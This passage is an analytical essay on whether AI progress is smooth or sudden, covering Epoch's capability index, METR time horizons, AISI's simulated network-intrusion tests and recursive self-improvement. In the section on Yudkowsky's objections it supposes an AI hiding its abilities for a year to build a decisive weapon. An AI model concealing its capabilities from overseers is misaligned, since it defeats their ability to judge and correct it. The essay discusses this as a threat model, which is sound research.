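Averaging raw scores would not give a fair index, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Epoch instead assumes that each model has one level of capability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

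1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between numbers matter, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

The formula also explains why scores on a single test rise so steeply in the middle of their range. The table shows scores on an invented test with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.35, as the index rises by 14 points a year, or 5 points about every four months.

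| Capability index | Score on the test | Gain since the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.5% | |
| 150 | 3% | 2 points |
| 155 | 15% | 12 points |
| 160 | 50% | 35 points |
| 165 | 85% | 35 points |
| 170 | 97% | 12 points |
| 175 | 99.5% | 2 points |

Capability rises at a constant rate throughout, but most of the visible progress happens in less than a year and a half. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, roughly followed this curve. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models were released only seven months apart and are 12.5 points apart on the index. On the curve in the table, a rise from 10% to 88% takes 12 points.

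Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than that. On the same curve, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 17 index points, but the models with those scores are about 12 points apart. ARC-AGI-3 may have a steeper curve. The newer models may also have improved more at exploring unfamiliar games than at most other things, which would make Kamradt's "step change" real but narrow. The designers looked for tasks that people found easy and models at the time failed, so scores were likely to start near zero and then rise steeply.

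The score depends partly on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. That 37-percentage-point difference is larger than the 33 points separating Astra from Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness.

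Particular abilities can jump even while an index rises steadily, because a large gain on one test out of dozens barely moves the index. The index also gives almost no information about tasks that no model can do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points to a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Extrapolating from the abilities in that table would have missed the ones that mattered most by 2025.

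### Were reasoning models a one-time gain?

Reasoning models are the clearest recent candidate for a one-time gain. Earlier language models began answering immediately, but o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, first write out a long chain of reasoning. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely.

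Epoch AI publishes the score of every model that set a record on its index, and the gains come out as follows:

| Period | Record at the start and end | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3.8 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0; o1, 142.7 | 12.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | o1, 142.7; GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 12.4 | 13 |
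| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1; Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.4 | 15 |

Individual models appear to show a jump in late 2024, followed by steady progress at several times the old rate. The jump is smaller when we compare whole trends. Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. The non-reasoning line rose by about 6 points a year, so the jump was equivalent to about nine months of progress at that rate, a much smaller discontinuity than the one for transatlantic flight.

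Reasoning models brought both a jump in level and a steeper slope. Their trend line rises by 14 points a year, and by September 2026 it was about 20 points above where the older line would have been. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest, or about three-quarters of the difference so far.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on GPT-4, which was unusually good for its time. No model beat its score for almost a year, and that score is about 3 points above Epoch's line for models without reasoning. If the first row of the table started from that line instead of from GPT-4's score, the gain in that row would be between 5 and 6 points a year instead of 3.

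Reasoning may not explain all of the faster slope either. The best score among models without it rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best overall scores to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The date is imprecise, but something else may also have improved at about the same time.

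Epoch also re-estimates every score when new results come in. One edition gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, which would make the first gain 4.2 points instead of 3.8. Gemini 3 Pro's score went from 153.99 to 153.06. These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty about early models. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so we can't measure the earlier rate of improvement precisely. Still, the difference between 6 and 14 points a year is too large to come from rounding.

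### Will gains from reinforcement learning run out?

In the earlier example of case A, the old slope returned after three years. The old slope has not returned in the two years since o1-preview, but a one-time opportunity can take longer than that to use up, and several researchers think reinforcement learning is one.

Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that reinforcement learning had started as a small part of the cost of training, so developers could increase it tenfold every few months. If it used 1% of a developer's computing power and grew tenfold every four months, while the total grew fourfold a year, it would take up all of that computing power in about ten months. After that it could grow no faster than the total, so its growth would fall from 1,000-fold a year to fourfold. Josh You expected developers to approach this limit as early as 2026.

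The philosopher Toby Ord adds that reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the computation it uses. When a model learns from text, its prediction is compared with the real text at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord also argues that much of the gain comes from letting models think for longer, which makes every use more expensive. He expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

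Costs are rising. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But capability gains have not slowed yet. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly more than Epoch's 14.

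This is modest evidence against an early end to the gains. Developers may not have reached the limit as soon as You expected, or a new source of progress may have arrived in time to replace the old one. Erdil considers the switch to longer reasoning one of many discontinuities we should expect over the next decade. If he is right, each source of gains can run out while the overall rate of progress stays high, as with the engineers who find a new 15-point opportunity every three years.

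### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its time horizon.

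| METR's measurements | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3-fold |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

All the recent figures show faster growth than the long-run average, which agrees with the Epoch index. They aren't precise enough to show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

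*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new suite has much longer tasks, and the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

But doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

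GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in February 2025. Three of the four doublings between them were in the easy range. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and all of that increase was in the harder range. If Fithian is right, METR's plot makes early progress look too fast compared with later progress, so ability may have accelerated more than the change in doubling time suggests.

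The tasks may be a bigger problem, since a computer can check the answers to most of them, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's update also included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on that work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

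Records of real work suggest a much shorter horizon. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So the tasks these agents complete about half the time are ones that would take a person a few hours, not a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest.

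OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they keep delegating harder ones, the success rate will understate progress. The rate also varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Both sets of figures show rapid improvement without an obvious jump, but they support different conclusions about how far the improvement extends beyond tasks with a clear right answer.

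There may have been a jump in the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, which is called chain of thought (CoT). *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast this length. Its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If the true figure is 30 minutes, Astra reached it about three years earlier than *Think Fast* estimated.

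The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. Its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes would be more than a year early. The result also suggests that Astra has improved at something besides using longer written reasoning.

### Was Claude Mythos off trend?

People also disagree about whether progress changed pace in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some analysts thought Anthropic had made a one-time gain by building a larger class of model than its previous best, and that later models would improve from that higher level at the old rate. Others thought Anthropic had begun to improve its models faster, mainly because AI was now helping with the research.

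METR's time horizons can't be used to answer this, because Mythos was one of the models too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Epoch's index shows no break from the trend for the field as a whole. Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model of the Mythos class, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line. Even if Mythos Preview had been just as capable in March, it would have been only about three months ahead of the trend.

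Epoch's scores do show an acceleration if we look only at Anthropic. Its best public models gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year up to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic had been behind OpenAI in 2025, so some of this was catching up. The ratio also depends on which model comes last. It falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released six weeks after Fable 5 and which scored slightly lower.

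The best evidence for a lasting change comes from unreleased models. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR interview its staff and examine internal data, including these models' test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, improvement since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain.

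In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he had doubted the idea of a single step at Mythos but accepted that it was consistent with the public models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He thinks that explanation no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included.

His conclusion depends on data that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating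 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Two newer public models offer a better test. Anthropic released them on 9 November and describes them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Epoch trend for that date is about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. If Anthropic had kept improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate since Sonnet 4.5, its best model would score about 174. A score near 168 would fit the field's existing trend, while one well above 174 would be hard to explain without a faster rate or another jump.

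## When do small gains in ability have sudden effects in the world?

Steady progress on tests can have sudden effects in the world. The engineering program in the invented example solved five more problems every year, but in one of those years its contracts went from 6 to 36. Whether real systems behave like this depends on what else has to happen before an improvement in ability produces a useful result.

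### Long chains of steps

Many jobs are worthless until someone finishes them, and finishing can take hundreds of steps. Suppose that one mistake ruins the job and that each step goes wrong with probability *e*. The chance of completing *n* steps is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is also the formula for the physicists' 500 steps of reasoning. When *e* is small, this chance falls to one-half at about 0.69/*e* steps. A worker with a 1% error rate has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that number to 138.

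| Error rate per step | Length with even odds | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 steps | 0.03% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 2% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 61% |
| 0.125% | 554 steps | 78% |

If the error rate halves every year, the length in the middle column doubles every year without any jump. But a customer who only needs 200-step jobs will see the tool go from almost always failing to usually working within three years.

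Customers won't all start using the tool at the same time, though. Those who can easily check the result might use it when it succeeds 13% of the time, since eight attempts will usually include a success. A customer who can't tolerate a single failure won't use it even at 78%. These differences spread the effects over several years.

The ability to notice and repair mistakes also matters. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1% and a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps. Learning to check its own work would let it do jobs ten times as long, even if it still made mistakes as often.

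### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between computers and work out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

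In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of an attack and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, 38% more, and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. A thief who wants the data would care only about the increase in complete attacks, because a partial attack doesn't obtain it.

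AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the later version also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

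The simple error chain fits these results only roughly. If every step were equally likely to end the attack, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview both finished less often than this predicts. The later steps may be harder, or a few obstacles may stop most attempts. In either case, a model that learns to get past one difficult obstacle could suddenly complete many more steps.

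Mistakes also don't necessarily ruin an attack, because a model can try again until it has used its budget of 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached this limit. An attacker with more money might therefore succeed more often with the same model.

It's unclear how well these results carry over to real companies. AISI points out that the simulated network has no staff looking for intruders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to measure how long a task models can complete, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. It can't yet tell whether these two results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

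### Contests

A small advantage can also have a sudden effect when rivals compete for a prize that they can't share. Elo ratings predict how often the better player will win a single game, but a prize often depends on many encounters. Suppose two trading firms compete for the same deals, and whichever wins more of them drives the other out of business. A firm with a 52% chance of winning each deal has about a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001 deals, and it will almost certainly win most of 10,001.

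A firm that improves from winning 48% of deals to 52% therefore raises its chance of surviving the 1,001-deal contest from 10% to 90%. Most of the benefit comes as it overtakes its rival. Winner-take-all markets among people, such as textbook publishing, magnify small differences in much the same way.

Contests mostly affect who gets the prize and may hardly change its total size. The winning firm's profits come largely from deals its rival would otherwise have made, so the world is only slightly richer. A country that gained a small but decisive military advantage might transform world politics without changing economic output. Economic statistics are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of sudden effect.

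The advantage may also disappear quickly if rivals can buy the same system. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The outcome depends on who gets access first and how long repairs take.

### Feedback and the first nuclear reactor

An AI that helps to improve AI could have much larger effects, because each gain might lead to others. Suppose every improvement makes *k* further improvements of the same size possible. A single improvement then leads to a total of

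1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the total grows without limit until something reduces *k*.

Yudkowsky introduces this idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The team raised *k* by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing rods before the pile reached that point.

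They then pulled out one rod in stages. Each time, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off. After the final pull, *k* was 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. The immediate neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946. If they alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

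The reactor shows that the speed of a runaway process depends on how long each round takes, as well as on whether *k* is above 1, though Yudkowsky doesn't argue that AI must behave like uranium. Building a chip factory takes years, while a change to a program can take effect almost immediately. If an AI could sustain its own improvement only by getting better chips made, people would have much longer to react than if it could do so by rewriting its software.

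### Would AI progress run away?

Yudkowsky calls one possible outcome an "intelligence fizzle". If the benefit of research grows only with the logarithm of the effort, 1,000 units of effort yield about 6.9 units of benefit. Reinvesting them adds less than 0.01. Even millions of artificial von Neumanns might then accomplish only a little more than one would.

*k* may also be only slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes a view like this to Hanson. AIs would do a growing share of the economy's work, and growth would speed up gradually. The change would still be enormous, since Hanson has predicted that the economy could eventually take between a month and a year to double.

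Yudkowsky argues for a much larger *k* on the grounds that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody used them to add neurons or speed them up. An AI could use its discoveries to improve the machinery that made them.

AI Impacts replies that positive feedback is common but very rarely fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception therefore has to show more than that a feedback loop exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

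The formula for *k* supports Christiano if *k* rises slowly. At *k* = 0.9, every improvement that people made would eventually lead to ten, so developers would probably notice the acceleration before *k* passed 1, although most of those ten would take many rounds to arrive. If one new model raised *k* from 0.6 to 1.1, developers would get no such warning.

### Bottlenecks and the weakest link

Feedback and the economic effects of better AI can both stall if one essential part of the work doesn't improve. The economist Michael Kremer described this problem in his O-ring theory (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin good work on the others.

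Suppose a product needs ten tasks, with nine done at 90% quality and one at 30%. Its value is 0.9⁹ × 0.3, or about 12% of the maximum. Perfecting the nine better tasks raises the value only to 30%, because the weak task limits the benefit of improving the others. If the weak task then also becomes perfect, the value jumps from 30% to 100%.

Cyberattacks seem to have a weak link of this kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a security company's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. But its success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

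If an attack needed all three skills, and success at one didn't affect the others, the chance of success would have risen from 41% to 52%. It could rise further only if the model got better at evasion. Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

### Automating the last task

Bottlenecks limit speed as well as quality. Suppose a job has ten tasks that each take a person a week, and a machine does any task it has learned 100 times as fast. After the machine learns one task, the whole job takes 9.01 weeks instead of 10. After it learns five, the job takes 5.05 weeks. After it learns nine, the job takes 1.09 weeks, which is about 9 times as fast as without the machine.

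When the machine learns the tenth task, the job takes a tenth of a week, 100 times as fast as without the machine. Automating that last task makes the job 11 times as fast, a bigger gain than the first nine brought together. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer engineering that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers this rule a crux, and would expect a slow takeoff if it did not limit how much people and machines gain from working together.

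AI Impacts discusses a related argument that uneven skills can lead to sudden effects. A self-driving car has to be safe enough in every situation before people allow it on the road, and by then it may be far better than a person at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that machines seldom have to replace a person all at once and can usually help people first, even if less efficiently.

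Replacement can also be gradual within a single task. A machine might handle 50% of the cases in the tenth task, then 80%, then 95%, while a person handles the rest. In the ten-task example, the job's speed would then rise from about 9 times the original to about 17, then 34, then 67 times. This is a very steep rise, but people would see it coming. A real jump requires either a last task that the machine can barely help with until it can do all of it, or customers who won't accept partial automation.

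Some jobs, such as getting a new vaccine to patients, may never lose their last bottleneck.

### Christiano's economic argument

Christiano expects gradual effects because a more powerful system will replace slightly weaker ones that people are already using.

This also answers the worry that software can spread across the world as soon as one copy exists. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which people can copy onto millions of computers at almost no cost. Those computers already have a slightly worse player, so users switch gradually and gain little when they do. Easy copying can make an existing jump larger, but it's hard to see how it could create one. If human-level AI appeared today with no predecessor, it might spread very fast, but its appearance would already be a jump in capability.

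Christiano's view leads him to expect a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, so he expects several years of extraordinary growth before anything faster.

A hypothetical economy shows that his criterion differs from the definition of a discontinuity. AI starts as 0.1% of the economy, and everything else grows by 3% a year. The table shows how fast total output grows if the AI part triples each year, and if it grows fivefold each year.

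| Year | Growth of total output if the AI part triples | Growth of total output if the AI part grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 8% | 44% |
| 5 | 16% | 145% |
| 6 | 37% | |
| 7 | 78% | |
| 8 | 129% | |

If the AI part triples every year, output roughly triples during years 4 to 7, before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano would call that a slow takeoff. If the AI part grows fivefold every year, output rises by only 75% in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is fast. In both cases, the AI part grows at a constant rate, without a break.

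Even in the slow case, total growth looks almost normal for three years. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* similarly argues that AI could develop gradually but have little effect on the economy until it is about to transform it. AI companies' revenue is also growing roughly threefold, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, though nobody knows how long that can last.

### Yudkowsky's objections

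Yudkowsky doubts that output will give this much warning, partly because of regulation. He has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can take years to approve the car and a dangerous AI wouldn't ask for approval. An AI might also deceive people. Astral Codex Ten imagines one whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy might be to hide its abilities for a year, so the economy would change little until it was too late.

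Both objections are about whether economic output reflects what AI can do, and both are compatible with capability growing smoothly. How strong they are depends on how many valuable uses of AI need approval. Programming, for example, usually doesn't. If AI greatly increased what programmers produced, the effect could show up in economic output long before regulators approved every car.

Yudkowsky also disagrees about capability itself. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by enlarging one that had failed, and he expects transformative AI to depend on a similar discovery. This is harder to reconcile with Christiano's argument, because a machine that almost flies is of little use to passengers. But the first aeroplanes that flew weren't much use to passengers either, and it took sixteen more years of improvement before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop.

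### More code, but not many more products

Programming is a good place to look for the economic effects of AI, since models are especially good at it and programmers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but that software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If coding originally took about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for customers. The calculation is rough because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase in activity, 180%, which may not apply to all the programmers whose releases increased. Some of the extra code may also have had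 little value.

The weak effect on downloads suggests a further bottleneck, which is people's limited time for new programs. Each new release may mostly take users from other programs, so more software can add almost nothing to the total benefit unless the new programs are better than the old ones.

Most companies report even smaller effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, far below the 19% annual growth that Christiano's criterion requires.

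The survey doesn't rule out a rapid change later. Much of the three-year period came before AI agents were useful, and executives may not notice small improvements in their employees' work. The invented economy also showed almost nothing unusual in its first three years. Output figures miss some benefits too. When researchers asked people in online experiments how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, the estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

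### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate whether feedback in AI research is strong enough to run away. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the answer depends on a product of three quantities, which plays the same role as *k*:

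- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first quantity to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year. For the third quantity, they estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product therefore reaches 1 if each point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

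The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since the company introduced its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. On their figures, *k* is about 0.6, which would eventually make progress a little over twice as fast as without feedback, but no faster. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a *k* well below 1.

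The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Other research puts the annual improvement in algorithms at tenfold instead of threefold. On the other hand, the fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own impressions, and a METR survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Combining these figures, and still assuming that research effort triples every year, gives the following values of *k*:

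| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Researchers twice as productive | Researchers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only the most favourable combination is above 1, and it assumes that making engineers four times as productive makes research as a whole four times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments.

The gain per point may also have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity had risen by only 40% over the first eight points and then reached four times its original level over the next eight, the recent gain would be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is probably growing.

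### The laboratories' own figures

The use of AI for research seems to be growing rapidly, judging by AI companies' own figures. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

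These figures don't measure how much faster research is going. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, as the gap between coding activity and software releases suggests. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in spending on AI assistance, and its starting share may have been tiny. Claude's improvement at research decisions is more relevant, since judgment is one of the tasks people have expected to remain a bottleneck.

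Computing power may be another bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company can test only slightly more of them, research won't go ten times as fast. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power have been inconclusive.

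Feedback could also produce a spurt that soon ends. Imagine that training a model requires two processes of equal cost, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would then slow until AI could help with the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency by using the rest.

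Faster AI research might not have much effect outside the laboratories at first. Cunningham and his co-authors think progress in the near term is more likely to speed up on tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than on economically useful work in general. Mathematicians could see old problems solved in quick succession while most businesses notice little change.

To test whether computing power is the constraint, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
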